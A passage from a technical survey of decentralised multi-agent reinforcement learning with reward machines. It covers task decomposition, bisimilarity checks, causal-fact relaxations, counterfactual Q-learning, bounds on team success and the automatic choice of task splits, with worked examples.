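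The bisimilarity test does not detect this failure, which is in the labelling. Agent 2's machine still has Y before G, so the composition still requires Y first and remains bisimilar to the team machine.

Each agent needs a local labelling function Lᵢ that depends only on its own position and machine state. The function outputs an event whenever the event could be happening, given what the agent can observe. The agents that share an event check with one another, and the event counts only if all their local functions output it. In the original split, agent 1's function outputs Y when agent 1 is on the yellow button. Agent 2's function outputs Y wherever agent 2 stands, as long as its machine is in u_I, because agent 1 might be on the button. Both functions then output Y exactly when agent 1 presses the button.

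If only agent 2 has Y in its set, agent 2's function would have to detect from agent 2's position that agent 1 has pressed a button elsewhere, which no function can do. Neary and colleagues call a labelling function decomposable if suitable local functions exist. Their guarantee about agents moving in an environment requires both decomposability and bisimilarity.

Dropping Y from agent 2's event set instead makes the split fail the bisimilarity test. Agents 2 and 3 could then agree on G at the start, so the composition would accept the sequence G, Y, 2on, 3on, R, Goal, which the team machine rejects.

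Agent 1 therefore has to bring about event Y, while agent 2 only has to observe it. A local event set does not record this difference in roles. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) separates the two roles and assigns each occurrence of an event individually.

### The theorem and its last sentence

Let ξ be a sequence of events, and let Pᵢ(ξ) be the same sequence without the events outside Σᵢ, which is how agent i experiences it. Write 𝓡(ξ) = 1 if ξ takes the team machine 𝓡 from its initial state to a final one, and 𝓡(ξ) = 0 otherwise. For this purpose, a sequence counts as 0 if it contains an event for which the machine has no transition at that point. Theorem 1 of Neary and colleagues concerns a team machine 𝓡 that is bisimilar to the parallel composition of its projections 𝓡₁, …, 𝓡ₙ. For every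 sequence ξ,

𝓡(ξ) = 1 if and only if 𝓡ᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

The proof has two steps. First, the team machine and the composition start in paired states, and bisimilarity keeps their states paired after every event. Paired states are either both final or both non-final, so the team machine finishes on ξ exactly when the composition does. Second, the composition's state lists the state each sub-task machine reaches after reading its own Pᵢ(ξ), and this list is final only if every entry is final.

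Neary and colleagues then add a sentence to the theorem: otherwise 𝓡(ξ) = 0 and 𝓡ᵢ(Pᵢ(ξ)) = 0 for all i. In other words, whenever the team fails, every sub-task machine returns 0. Their own buttons task is a counterexample. Take the sequence Y, G, 2on, 3on, R, in which everything has gone well but agent 1 has not yet reached the goal:

| Machine | Events it reads | Ends in | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
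| Team | Y, G, 2on, 3on, R | u₆ | 0 |
| Agent 1 | Y, R | {u₆} | 0 |
| Agent 2 | Y, G, 2on, R | {u₆, u₇} | 1 |
| Agent 3 | G, 3on, R | {u₆, u₇} | 1 |

The proof supports only the "if and only if". When the team fails, at least one sub-task machine returns 0, but the others may return 1. Neary and colleagues repeat the extra sentence in their second theorem, which covers agents in an environment.

The slip does not affect the guarantee that the team succeeds exactly when all the parts do. If the sentence were true, every sub-task machine would return 1 when the team succeeds and 0 when it fails, just like the team machine, and the idle robot in Repairs would again get the same reward as its teammates. Agents would then lose the credit for their own sub-tasks when the team does not finish, which Shah and colleagues count as an advantage of splitting.

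### Checking a split

To check bisimilarity, Neary and colleagues suggest building the parallel composition and applying the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which tests whether two finite automata are equivalent. Its running time is

O(|Σ| (|U| + |U_p|)),

where |Σ| is the number of events, |U| the number of states in the team machine and |U_p| the number in the composition. For the buttons task, the expression in brackets is 8 + 80, and multiplying by eight events gives 704. The cost is linear in the size of the composition, but that size can grow exponentially with the team. Ten sub-task machines with five states each have almost ten million combinations.

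For machines that come from projection, a program can avoid most of this work. If the team machine and the composition have agreed so far, the team machine's state u determines the composition's state, because each sub-task machine must be in the group that contains u. The program can therefore go through the team machine's states and check, for each event, whether the composition has a transition where the team machine has none. For each state u, it also checks whether all the groups are final when u is not. In the buttons task this takes 64 checks on events and eight on final states.

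If the test fails, the designer can add events to the local event sets and try again. If every agent observes every event, each projection is the team machine itself, so the test passes, but the task has not been split. The aim is to find small local event sets that still pass, and there are often several.

### What makes a split fail

*Cooperative Tasking for Deterministic Specification Automata* (Karimadini and Lin, 2011) studied the same question for automata without rewards and proved that the composed parts can always match every move of the team automaton. This also holds for the projection described above, since merging states never removes a transition that an agent can observe. A split can therefore go wrong only by allowing an event sequence that the team machine rules out, or by marking the task as finished when the team has not finished it.

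Karimadini and Lin give four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a faithful split. Two of them require that, wherever the team automaton offers a choice between two events or fixes their order, some agent has both events in its local event set, unless the choice or order does not matter.

The buttons task meets these conditions. Agent 2 observes both Y and G, so it can keep them in order. Agent 2 also observes G and 2on, agent 3 observes G and 3on, and agent 1 observes R and Goal. No agent observes both 2on and 3on, but these two events lead to u₅ in either order. If agent 2 could not observe Y, the task would no longer meet the conditions, because no agent would observe both Y and G.

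Another condition rules out sequences that mix events from different branches. Suppose robot 1 fetches either a red or a blue box and hands it over, and robot 2 must then paint it in the matching colour. If the handover is the only shared event, robot 2's machine permits either colour after it, so the composition accepts "fetch red, hand over, paint blue". Each pair of neighbouring events has an agent that observes both, but robot 2 doesn't learn the colour from the handover. Karimadini and Lin suggest letting both agents observe the first event of each branch, so that robot 2 would know which box robot 1 fetched.

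Their last condition deals with sub-task automata in which one event can lead to two different states. This can happen because their projection uses only the first merging condition. The second condition of Neary and colleagues prevents it by merging the two successor states, but the merging may lose a distinction that the team needs.

### The generator task

*Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which this happens. During a flood, agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door to be unlocked and then starts a generator in the room behind it. If agent 2 starts the generator before agent 1 has closed the pipe, the team fails permanently.

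Call the events Pipe, Door and Power. Four states of the team machine matter here:

- u₂: the door is open and the pipe still leaks
- u₃: the door is open and the pipe is closed
- u₄: agent 2 has started the generator during the flood, and no later event can earn a reward
- u₅: the task is complete.

The event Pipe moves the machine from u₂ to u₃, and Power moves it from u₂ to u₄ and from u₃ to u₅. Agent 1 observes Pipe and Door, and agent 2 observes Door and Power, so Door is a shared event. Agent 1 does not communicate whether it has closed the pipe.

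Since agent 2 does not observe Pipe, the first merging condition puts u₂ and u₃ in one group. Power leads from these two states to u₄ and u₅, so the second condition merges u₄ and u₅. This group is final because it contains u₅. Agent 2's machine now outputs 1 for starting the generator after the door opens, whether this completes the task or ruins it.

Corazza and colleagues point to the sequence Door, Power, Pipe. On this sequence, Agent 1's machine reads Door, Pipe and Agent 2's reads Door, Power. Both return 1, but the team machine is stuck in u₄ and returns 0, so the split fails the strict test. The split also fails the conditions of Karimadini and Lin, because the order of Pipe and Power matters and neither agent observes both.

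The designer could repair the split by adding Pipe to agent 2's local event set. Agent 2's machine would then be the whole team machine, and agent 1 would have to send a message when it closes the pipe. Corazza and colleagues are interested in teams that cannot communicate so freely.

### Using facts about the environment

In the generator task, the problematic sequence can never happen because a one-way ramp leads from the pipe down to the door. Once agent 1 has gone down the ramp, it cannot go back to the pipe. It can complete its sub-task only by closing the pipe before it unlocks the door, so if it completes the sub-task, the room is safe by the time agent 2 can enter.

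The strict test compares only the machines, so it cannot use this fact about the environment. Corazza and colleagues relax the test by letting an expert supply such facts in a temporal logic-based causal diagram, a graph whose nodes are temporal logic formulas and whose arrows represent causal links between them. The diagram for the generator task contains one fact, that Pipe never occurs after Door.

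A program converts the diagram into a finite automaton, the causal automaton C, which accepts the sequences that agree with the diagram. Here it has three states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when Door occurs, and moves to a rejecting third state if Pipe follows. It never leaves the rejecting state. The relaxed test then composes both sides with C and asks whether

𝓡 ∥ C is bisimilar to (𝓡₁ ∥ … ∥ 𝓡ₙ) ∥ C,

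where ∥ stands for parallel composition. A run now ends in a final state only if the reward machine has finished and C accepts the sequence.

| Sequence | Team machine returns 1 | All sub-task machines return 1 | C accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe, Door, Power | yes | yes | yes |
| Door, Pipe, Power | yes | yes | no |
| Door, Power, Pipe | no | yes | no |
| Door, Power | no | no | yes |

The team machine and its parts disagree only on the third sequence. C rejects it, so neither side finishes on it after the composition.

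After Door and Power, the composed sub-task machines have a transition on Pipe and the team machine has none. This difference would normally break bisimilarity, but Corazza and colleagues let C move alone when the reward machine has no transition for an event. Both sides can then read Pipe and end up in the rejecting state.

If a split passes the relaxed test and the facts in the diagram are true, the conclusion of Theorem 1 holds for every event sequence that can occur in the environment. The team succeeds on such a sequence exactly when all the parts do.

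Any split that passes the strict test also passes the relaxed one, so adding true facts cannot invalidate a valid split. Suppose a pairing of states shows that the team machine and the composed parts are bisimilar. We can extend this pairing by matching ⟨u, q⟩ with ⟨v, q⟩ whenever u and v form a pair and q is a state of C. The two copies of C start in the same state and read the same events, so they are always in the same state. The extended pairing therefore meets the conditions for bisimilarity.

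The opposite risk is that the expert's facts are false. A causal automaton that rejected every sequence would let any split pass, because neither side could ever finish. The relaxed test is therefore only as reliable as the expert's knowledge of the environment. If someone later built a path back up to the pipe, the guarantee for the generator task would no longer apply, even with the same reward machines.

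A split that passes the relaxed test can also leave an agent without information it needs. In the buttons task with Y missing from agent 2's local event set, the strict test fails because it doesn't rule out G coming before Y. The closed yellow region makes that order impossible, so the split would pass the relaxed test if the diagram included this fact. But agent 2 would still not know when the region opens. Corazza and colleagues model disappearing barriers by letting an agent's movement probabilities depend on the state of its own sub-task machine. Without Y, agent 2's machine is in the same state before and after the yellow region opens, so the model no longer fits the task.

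In the generator task, the guarantee also does not protect the team from agent 1's mistakes. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it can never complete its sub-task, so the team's reward is 0, as the theorem requires. But agent 2's machine still outputs 1 when agent 2 starts the generator in the flooded room, so agent 2 has no reason to wait.

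## Can agents trained separately succeed together?

A valid decomposition gives each agent its own reward machine, but the agents still have to learn how to act. Neary and colleagues train each agent alone, using a random signal in place of its teammates, and bring the team together only after training. They use a learning algorithm from the single-agent work on reward machines.

### One value table per stage

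Q-learning with reward machines keeps a separate table of values q_u(s, a) for each machine state u. An agent whose machine is in state u chooses its action from the table for u. Suppose it takes action a in environment state s and reaches s′, and the events of that step move the machine from u to u′ with reward r. The algorithm then makes the update

q_u(s, a) ← (1 − α) q_u(s, a) + α [r + γ max q_u′(s′, a′)],

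where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over the next action a′. If u′ is final, the term with γ is 0. Because the next value comes from the table for u′, what the agent knows about a later stage flows back into the table for the stage before it.

The algorithm then repeats the update for every other machine state, using the reward and next state that the machine would have produced from there. These are the counterfactual experiences described earlier.

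In the corridor with cells A, M and B, the agent has to visit A and then B, and the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ at A. Let all values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The agent first goes the wrong way, from M to B:

- In the table for u₀, the value of moving right from M becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.
- In the table for u₁, the same step would have completed the task, so the value becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

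The agent now walks back through M to A, which moves the machine to u₁, and turns round. Its step from A to M sets the value of moving right from A to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. When it enters B for the second time, it earns a real reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning on the same walk would have learned less:

| Entry in the table for u₁ | With counterfactual updates | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Move right from M | 0.75 | 0.5 |
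| Move right from A | 0.225 | 0 |

Each real step requires one update per machine state, and some of these updates are useless. For example, the agent's walk from B back to M also changes the value of B in the table for u₁, although the agent can never be in B while the machine is in u₁, because entering B would have ended the episode.

### What a single agent gained

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared counterfactual updates with ordinary Q-learning over pairs of environment state and machine state. In their office grid, an agent learned four tasks at once, such as delivering coffee without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, the agent using counterfactual updates reached optimal behaviour much sooner. The gap widened in a grid modelled on Minecraft, where tasks have more steps and rewards are rarer.

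They also tested a simulated running robot with six joints, which earned 1,000 points for each lap between two markers. The robot learned with neural networks instead of tables. When it used counterfactual experiences, it averaged nine laps per episode by the end of training. Without those experiences, it still moved no better than at random after 30 million steps and more than three days of computation.

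A third, hierarchical method learned one policy for each transition of the machine and a higher-level policy that chose which transition to aim for. It often learned faster at first but ended with worse behaviour. Its robot completed only about six laps because it ran at full speed to each marker and overshot, whereas the robot trained with counterfactual experiences learned to brake before the turn.

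Counterfactual updates help less when no stage offers an easier way to the reward. In a second task, the robot had to pass four markers and reach a fifth, and it earned 1,000 points only at the fifth. It could not reach the fifth marker without passing the others, so imagining a later machine state did not make the first reward any more likely. The hierarchical method did best on this task, and the counterfactual method was unreliable.

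### When nobody shows the agent the stage

All these methods give the agent the machine state as an input. A network with memory might instead work out the state from what it has seen. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested this with automata whose state the agent could not see. At each step, one symbol moves the automaton. The agent picks the symbol on about half of the steps, and the environment draws it at random on the rest. The agent sees every symbol and earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state.

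In the parity task, the number of 1s must end up even. Random play succeeds half the time. The best possible player succeeds three-quarters of the time, because it can always correct the count when it controls the last symbol and has a 50% chance otherwise. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by the best possible one, so random play scores 0.67 on parity and perfect play scores 1. He also trains a simple classifier called a probe to read the automaton's true state from the network's internal activity.

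The networks could hold the state. When Allchin trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, directly on the answers, it named the state correctly every time. Training on reward alone often failed to teach it the state. With A2C, a fairly weak learning algorithm, the network scored 0.66 on parity and the probe did not find the state. Five times as much training made no difference. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 0.8. On a harder task, deciding whether a binary number is divisible by 11, PPO scored only 0.46, and adding the true state as a training signal raised this by 0.43.

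Networks failed more often to encode the state of permutation automata, which can be identified before training. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same successor, so differences between states persist whatever symbols follow. Parity is an example. Allchin generated 153 random automata, and the trained networks failed to encode the state in 86 of the 103 permutation automata and in 20 of the 50 others. Most of these failures came with poor reward, and only 2 of the 106 networks that failed to encode the state scored 0.85 or more.

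A task-completion machine with a reachable final state is never a permutation automaton. The event that completes the task moves the machine from the last stage to the final state, and if that event occurs again, the machine stays in the final state, so two states share a successor. The buttons task therefore belongs to the easier group, along with seven automata that Allchin extracted from records of real business processes. The agents learned all seven. Hiding the machine state might therefore do little harm in many team tasks, but the 20 failures in the easier group mean a designer cannot count on it. In the method of Neary and colleagues, each agent always knows the state of its own sub-task machine, but the agents must exchange messages about shared events.

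### Training with simulated teammates

When several agents learn at once, the best action for each depends on what its teammates do, and the teammates are still changing their behaviour. This problem is called non-stationarity. Neary and colleagues avoid it by training each agent in an environment without teammates.

Agent i learns with its own sub-task machine, value tables and local labelling function Lᵢ. If no other agent shares an event, the machine reads it as soon as Lᵢ outputs it. A shared event normally needs the agreement of the teammates that share it, but they are absent during training, so the program simulates their agreement with probability 0.3 each time Lᵢ outputs such an event.

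For agent 2 in the buttons task, a successful training episode goes as follows:

1. L₂ outputs Y wherever agent 2 stands. The simulated agreement arrives after 3.3 steps on average, and the yellow region opens.
2. Agent 2 walks to the green button. It shares G with agent 3, so it has to stay on the button until the program simulates agent 3's agreement.
3. Agent 2 steps onto the red button. The event 2on is its own, so its machine moves on immediately.
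4. L₂ outputs R for as long as agent 2 stands there. When the agreement arrives, the machine outputs 1.

So agent 2 learns to wait on the red button without training with agent 3. At test time it follows the same policy, but real messages replace the random signal.

Neary and colleagues call this approach optimistic because the teammates' contributions always arrive eventually. They also arrive soon, so with γ = 0.9 a simulated wait reduces the value of what follows to 73% on average, while a real wait of 20 steps would reduce it to 12%. This matters little if the machine has only one path, since the agent has to wait anyway. But suppose an agent can either wait for a teammate to open a door or take a detour of ten extra steps, which reduces the value to 35%. Training would favour the door, even though the detour is better if the teammate really needs 20 steps. The choice of 0.3 can therefore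 affect what the agent learns.

### From sub-tasks to the team's task

Theorem 2 of Neary and colleagues links the agents' movements to the team's reward. It has three assumptions:

- The team machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition of the sub-task machines.
- The team's labelling function is decomposable into local ones, each of which outputs at most one event per step.
- The agents synchronise on shared events.

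Under these assumptions, the team machine returns 1 on a sequence of joint states if and only if every agent's sub-task machine returns 1 on the corresponding sequence of that agent's local states.

The proof is by induction on the steps of the sequence. Each state of agent i's machine is a group of team-machine states, and the team machine's initial state belongs to the group that forms agent i's initial state. If the team machine's state belongs to agent i's current group at one step, decomposability and synchronisation ensure that agent i's machine next reads exactly those team events that are in its local event set. The team machine's new state then belongs to agent i's new group.

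Decomposability requires that, for each event that is not happening, at least one agent can rule it out. For example, when agent 3 is off the red button, L₃ does not output R, which stops agents 1 and 2 from acting on an event that has not occurred.

Theorem 2 covers every possible sequence of states, but it does not tell a designer how often trained agents will produce a successful one. Theorem 3 gives bounds. Let V be the probability that the team completes its task under some joint policy, without discounting, and let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i's sub-task machine finishes under the same joint policy. If the assumptions of Theorem 2 hold, then for N agents

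max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

The upper bound holds because the team succeeds only when every agent does, so it cannot succeed more often than its weakest member. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two agents fail in the same episode, so their failure rates add up. For three agents with success rates of 0.95, the success rates sum to 2.85, and subtracting 2 gives a lower bound of 0.85.

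| Team | Lower bound | Upper bound | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents at 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10 agents at 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 10 agents at 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Ten agents that each succeed nine times out of ten could in principle fail every time as a team. Guaranteeing a team success rate of 0.9 with ten equally reliable agents requires each of them to reach 0.99.

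In practice, failures in tasks like these tend to coincide because the agents wait for one another. In the buttons task, if agent 1 never presses the yellow button, all three sub-task machines stay unfinished. Agent 1's machine also finishes last, because it still requires Goal after R has completed the other two machines. The team therefore succeeds exactly when agent 1 does, and V equals the upper bound.

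The values Vᵢ measure how often each agent succeeds in the real team, where agent 3 gets the event G only if agents 1 and 2 have done their work. In solo training the program supplies that event, so agent 3 may succeed almost every time, even though V₃ would be 0 in a team whose first agent stands still. Measuring the Vᵢ requires running the whole team, and one could then count the team's successes directly, so the bounds are more useful for setting targets in advance. Klukas and Neary set such targets by giving each sub-task a time limit and a required success probability, which their algorithm adjusts until the whole team should reach its own target.

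### The 2021 experiments

Neary and colleagues tested their method on ten-by-ten grids, with a 2% chance of slipping on each move and episodes of 1,000 steps. Besides the buttons task, they used a rendezvous task with either two or ten agents. All the agents must stand on one meeting cell at the same time, and then each must go to its own goal. They ran each method ten times and plotted the median number of steps the team needed to finish.

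They compared their decentralised agents with three kinds of learner:

- A centralised learner controls the whole team with one policy and uses Q-learning with the team's reward machine.
- Independent learners each keep their own value table and treat their teammates as part of the environment.
- Hierarchical independent learners choose among sub-goals such as "go to the yellow button" and separately learn how to reach each one.

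An agent without memory could not solve these tasks, so the independent and hierarchical learners also received a record of progress, such as which buttons the team had already pressed.

With two agents, the decentralised method learned more than ten times as fast as the centralised learner, but the hierarchical learners did slightly better. A team of two has little to coordinate, so separate training has less of an advantage.

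With ten agents, neither the independent nor the hierarchical learners found a successful team policy within the allowed training time, while the decentralised agents learned quickly. Adding teammates hardly changes what each agent has to learn in solo training: go to the meeting cell, wait there for the signal, then go to the goal. Agents that stand still do not slip, so those that arrive early can wait safely for the rest.

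In the buttons task, the decentralised agents learned to finish about 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical ones. Neary and colleagues suspect that the fixed list of sub-goals ruled out the best policies. The hierarchical Agent 1, for example, could choose to stay out of the coloured regions or, once the red button had worked, to head for the goal, but it had no sub-goal for waiting right at the edge of the red region. Neary and colleagues did not run the centralised learner on this task or on the ten-agent one because its value table would have needed too much memory.

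These results support separate training for tasks that fit its assumptions. The agents in these grids affect one another only through events, and a person chose local event sets that pass the validity test. The independent and hierarchical learners had a record of progress but no sub-tasks with their own rewards, so part of the advantage comes from the designer's work in splitting the task. The three tasks are also small enough for value tables.

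### Ending hopeless episodes early

An agent that trains alone can spend much of its time in episodes it can no longer win. In the generator task, agent 1 can no longer win if it unlocks the door before closing the pipe. Its sub-task machine accepts the two events in either order, so the machine doesn't indicate that the episode is lost.

Corazza and colleagues use the expert's causal facts to detect this. They combine the agent's machine with the causal automaton and give a reward of −1 for entering the automaton's rejecting state. The program then calculates the largest total reward still available from each combined state. After Door, the agent's machine can finish only by reading Pipe, which the causal automaton rejects at that point. The largest total still available is 0, so the program ends the episode and starts a new one. The penalty does not change which policies are best, because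 no real episode can reach the rejecting state.

One study compared its method with a centralised Q-learner on three tasks. In the generator task, over 50 runs, decentralised training with causal facts needed about a tenth as many steps to converge. Causal facts also helped the centralised learner.

In the laboratory task, either a fire or a radioactive spill has occurred, with equal probability. Agent 1 can detect only heat and agent 2 only radiation, and both must go to the tool that suits the accident. Over 50 runs, the decentralised agents again learned in far fewer steps than the centralised learner. One set of causal facts showed that the split was faithful, and a different set shortened training.

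Corazza and colleagues added one-way doors to the buttons task, along with signal lights that mark places from which an agent can no longer reach the red button. The decentralised agents solved this version in ten runs. The centralised learner did not converge within a million steps in either of its two runs, which needed a machine with 515 gigabytes of memory.

A centralised learner is a weak baseline on tasks of this size, as the 2021 experiments had already shown, so we learn more from these comparisons about decentralisation than about the causal facts. Ending episodes early is also risky if the expert is wrong. If agent 1 could in fact get back to the pipe, the program would end every episode in which the agent might have learned to do so.

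### When agents get in each other's way

Independent dynamics allow an agent to practise alone, because its movements then have the same effects in an empty environment as they do among teammates. This condition fails when agents can block one another. Shah and colleagues point out, for instance, that an agent that has finished its own sub-task may obstruct another.

Suppose two robots start at opposite ends of a corridor one cell wide, and each has to reach the other end. Trained alone, both learn to walk straight ahead. When they run together, they meet in the middle and stay there, so the team task and both sub-tasks fail. Neither robot can learn from practice alone to step aside, because its policy doesn't take the other's position as input. Theorems 2 and 3 still hold, since they do not depend on how the agents move, but we can no longer expect policies that succeeded in solo training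 to succeed in the team.

Klukas and Neary replace independent dynamics with the weaker assumption that each agent must have an idle policy, a way of waiting that does not interfere with the agents currently working. Agents that work at the same time may affect one another. In their main example, a knight, a king and a rook move through a maze and hold down pressure plates to open gates. A waiting piece stays on its plate and blocks nobody, because pieces can share a cell. They also train each policy from every position in which the previous stage could have left the team. Across three benchmarks with five training runs each, their teams completed the task in every final test. The robots in the corridor would not meet even this weaker assumption, because a robot that stands still in a narrow corridor is an obstacle.

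*Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) allows agents to interfere with each other all the time, but only if they are neighbours. The agents are the nodes of a graph, and an agent's next state depends on its own current state and action and those of the agents linked to it. A designer writes each agent's reward machine directly, so there is no team machine to split and no need for a theorem showing that the split is faithful. The team's objective is the average of the agents' rewards, and a high average does not guarantee that every agent finishes its task.

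A full q-function for agent i would have to take every agent's state, machine state and action as input. Hu and colleagues keep only the agents within κ links of agent i. The reason this can work is that influence travels one link per time step. An agent κ + 1 links away cannot affect agent i's reward until κ + 1 steps later, and by then discounting has reduced the effect. If no single reward exceeds R, the error from ignoring the distant agents is at most

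R/(1 − γ) × γ^(κ+1).

This bound shrinks exponentially as κ grows, but it starts high. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent's total reward cannot exceed 10, while the bound is 8.1 at κ = 1 and falls below 1 only at κ = 21. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much for small neighbourhoods, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

During training, an agent needs information from its neighbourhood to estimate values. But its policy uses only its own state and the state of its reward machine, so the agents do not have to communicate after training. The algorithm converges to an approximately stationary point, where small changes to the policies bring little improvement, though a better joint policy may exist.

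In the first experiment, six delivery drones shared two warehouses. A drone that tried to pick up a package succeeded with probability 0.9 if no other drone tried at the same warehouse at the same time. The drones did best, and came close to the optimum, with κ = 0, when each ignored all the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the larger value tables for κ = 1 and κ = 2 were too hard to fill.

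The second experiment used a model of COVID-19 in the 20 regions of Italy, with people travelling between them. Over four simulated weeks, each region chose daily between no restrictions, social distancing, travel controls and a lockdown. Its reward machine discouraged two consecutive weeks of either overloaded hospitals or lockdown. This time neighbours mattered, and with neural networks in place of tables, moving from κ = 0 to κ = 1 raised the total reward by 218%, while κ = 2 added another 4%. With κ = 1, the reward was also 119% higher than under an earlier rule that imposed a lockdown whenever hospitals came under too much strain. That rule was not designed to maximise this reward, so comparing values of κ is fairer.

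## Who should do which part, and can that be learned?

Neary and colleagues chose the local event sets by hand. A designer who does this often has many valid splits to choose from. In the buttons task, the events 2on and 2off naturally belong to agent 2, and 3on and 3off to agent 3. Each of the other four events, Y, G, R and Goal, can go to any of the seven non-empty groups of the three agents, which gives 7⁴ = 2,401 possible splits.

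Of these, 169 pass the bisimilarity test. In all 169, agents 2 and 3 both observe G and R, at least one agent observes both Y and G, and at least one observes both R and Goal.

The test does not account for the layout of the grid. One of the 169 splits gives Y only to agent 2 and Goal only to agent 3, which leaves agent 1 with no events. But in the grid, walls separate agent 1 from its teammates, and agent 1 is the one that has to press the yellow button and walk to the goal. With no events in its machine, it would never be rewarded for doing either.

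Shah and colleagues therefore distinguish valid splits from feasible ones, in which the agents can learn to carry out their parts in the given environment. Several splits may be feasible, and some let the team finish sooner or make learning easier.

### Searching by score

Smith, Neary and Topcu (2023) automated the choice in *Automatic Decomposition of Reward Machines for Decentralized Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. As Shah and colleagues describe the method, a program generates the valid splits and scores each one on three factors:

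- Size: the average local event set should be small.
- Balance: the sets should be similar in size.
- Utility: the events should be valuable to the agents that get them, according to a function that the designer supplies.

The designer can also list events that a particular agent must or must not have. Shah and colleagues barred agents 1 and 3 from having 2on and 2off this way. In the Repairs task, they required every robot to observe the signal from headquarters.

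Size and balance can be misleading, as three valid splits of the buttons task show:

| Split | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Y, R, Goal | Y, G, 2on, 2off, R | G, 3on, 3off, R | 12 |
| Most balanced | Y, G, R, Goal | G, 2on, 2off, R | G, 3on, 3off, R | 12 |
| Smallest | none | Y, G, 2on, 2off, R | G, 3on, 3off, R, Goal | 10 |

The balanced split is the same size as the handmade one and better balanced. But agent 2 no longer observes Y, so it gets no signal when the yellow region opens. This may do little harm here, because agent 2 can keep trying to enter the region until it gets through. The smallest split is the infeasible one that leaves agent 1 idle.

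A utility function could rule out that split by assigning a high value to Y and Goal for agent 1, but the designer would already have to know the layout to write it. In reinforcement learning, the agents usually start without this knowledge, and the search by score cannot use what they learn during training.

### Trying out ten splits during training

Shah and colleagues use the agents' results to choose between splits. Their method, LOTaD (Learning Optimal Task Decompositions), starts with the ten valid splits that score best on size and balance. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of the ten and gives each agent its sub-task machine from that split. It records how much reward each agent earns and gradually picks the more successful splits more often.

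Training ten separate teams would waste experience, because the splits overlap. All the agents therefore share one neural network, a task-conditioned policy, which takes the sub-task as part of its input. Each agent runs its own copy and feeds it four things:

- its own observation of the environment
- a code for the split in use
- the state of its own sub-task machine
- a code for the overall task and the state of the team machine.

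Suppose in one split, robot 1 only has to go to headquarters. Even if this split is poor, robot 1 learns a route it can reuse in a split where it must go to headquarters and then to the red station.

For each sub-task, the program keeps a value estimate, which is a weighted sum of past rewards. If r_h is the agent's reward the h-th time it tried the sub-task, the estimate after attempt H is

V = r_H + αr_{H−1} + α²r_{H−2} + … + α^H r₀.

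When α is below 1, recent rewards count for more, which makes sense because the policy keeps improving. For example, with α = 0.9, an agent that failed twice and then succeeded twice has an estimate of 1.9, while one that succeeded twice and then failed twice has about 1.54.

In the reported experiments, though, Shah and colleagues set α to 1, so old rewards never faded and both agents would have had an estimate of 2. As written, the formula then gives a running total that can only grow as the program reuses a split. This would favour splits the program had already picked often, unless it also divided the total by the number of attempts.

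The score of a split is the average of its agents' value estimates. To choose a split, the program uses the upper confidence bound rule, a standard way to choose among options whose payoffs are uncertain. In its usual form, the rule picks the option with the largest value of

average reward + β√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times the program has tried this option, N is the number of trials overall and β sets how much to explore. Suppose N = 100 and β = 0.5, the value in the experiments. A split with an average reward of 0.6 over 50 trials scores 0.75. A split with an average of 0.3 over only 4 trials scores 0.84, so the program tries that one next.

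Exploration is especially important early on, because the agents are still bad at every sub-task and a low reward may mean only that they have not practised that one yet.

### When a finished agent blocks the others

The Repairs grid has a hazardous region that only one robot can occupy at a time. The robots do not know it exists, so the designer cannot write a rule about it into the reward machine.

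Suppose robot 3 has to visit the yellow station and robot 2 the red one, and both stations are inside the region. Robot 3 gets there first and completes its sub-task, which earns it all the reward its machine can give. It has no information about robot 2's sub-task, so it has no reason to leave. Robot 2 cannot enter, so the team fails even though the split is valid. As with the two robots in the narrow corridor, training each robot alone would not reveal the problem.

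Shah and colleagues train the agents together and add the state of the team machine to each policy's input, so robot 3 can detect that the red station still needs a visit. They also give the agents a small reward when the team completes the whole task, which gives robot 3 an incentive to leave the region.

The team reward brings back a little of the credit assignment problem, because an idle robot again earns something, although much less than for completing its own sub-task. Showing every agent the team machine also requires them all to have the same information about events throughout the episode, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical in some settings.

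### Five environments and two ablations

Shah and colleagues tested LOTaD on five tasks. Two of them come from Overcooked, a benchmark in which agents cook together in a small kitchen. The agents have to put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it.

| Environment | Agents | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | 3 | Only one robot fits in the hazardous region |
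| Cooperative Buttons | 3 | The buttons task, except that any agent may reach the goal |
| Four-Buttons | 2 | The team must press yellow before red |
| Overcooked, Cramped-Corridor | 2 | Only one agent at a time can use the pot |
| Overcooked, Asymmetric-Advantages | 2 | The agents are in separate rooms with different resources |

One baseline, ATAD, was Smith and co-authors' method, which fixes a single split before training. The other, Monolithic, gave every agent the whole team machine. All three methods used the PPO learning algorithm, with five training runs per environment.

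LOTaD earned the highest reward in all five environments, and Monolithic consistently earned the lowest. ATAD's results varied widely between runs. Many splits tied for the best score and ATAD chose among them arbitrarily, so its success depended on which one it chose. The training curves slightly favour LOTaD, because they show the best result among its ten candidates at each moment, while ATAD had only one.

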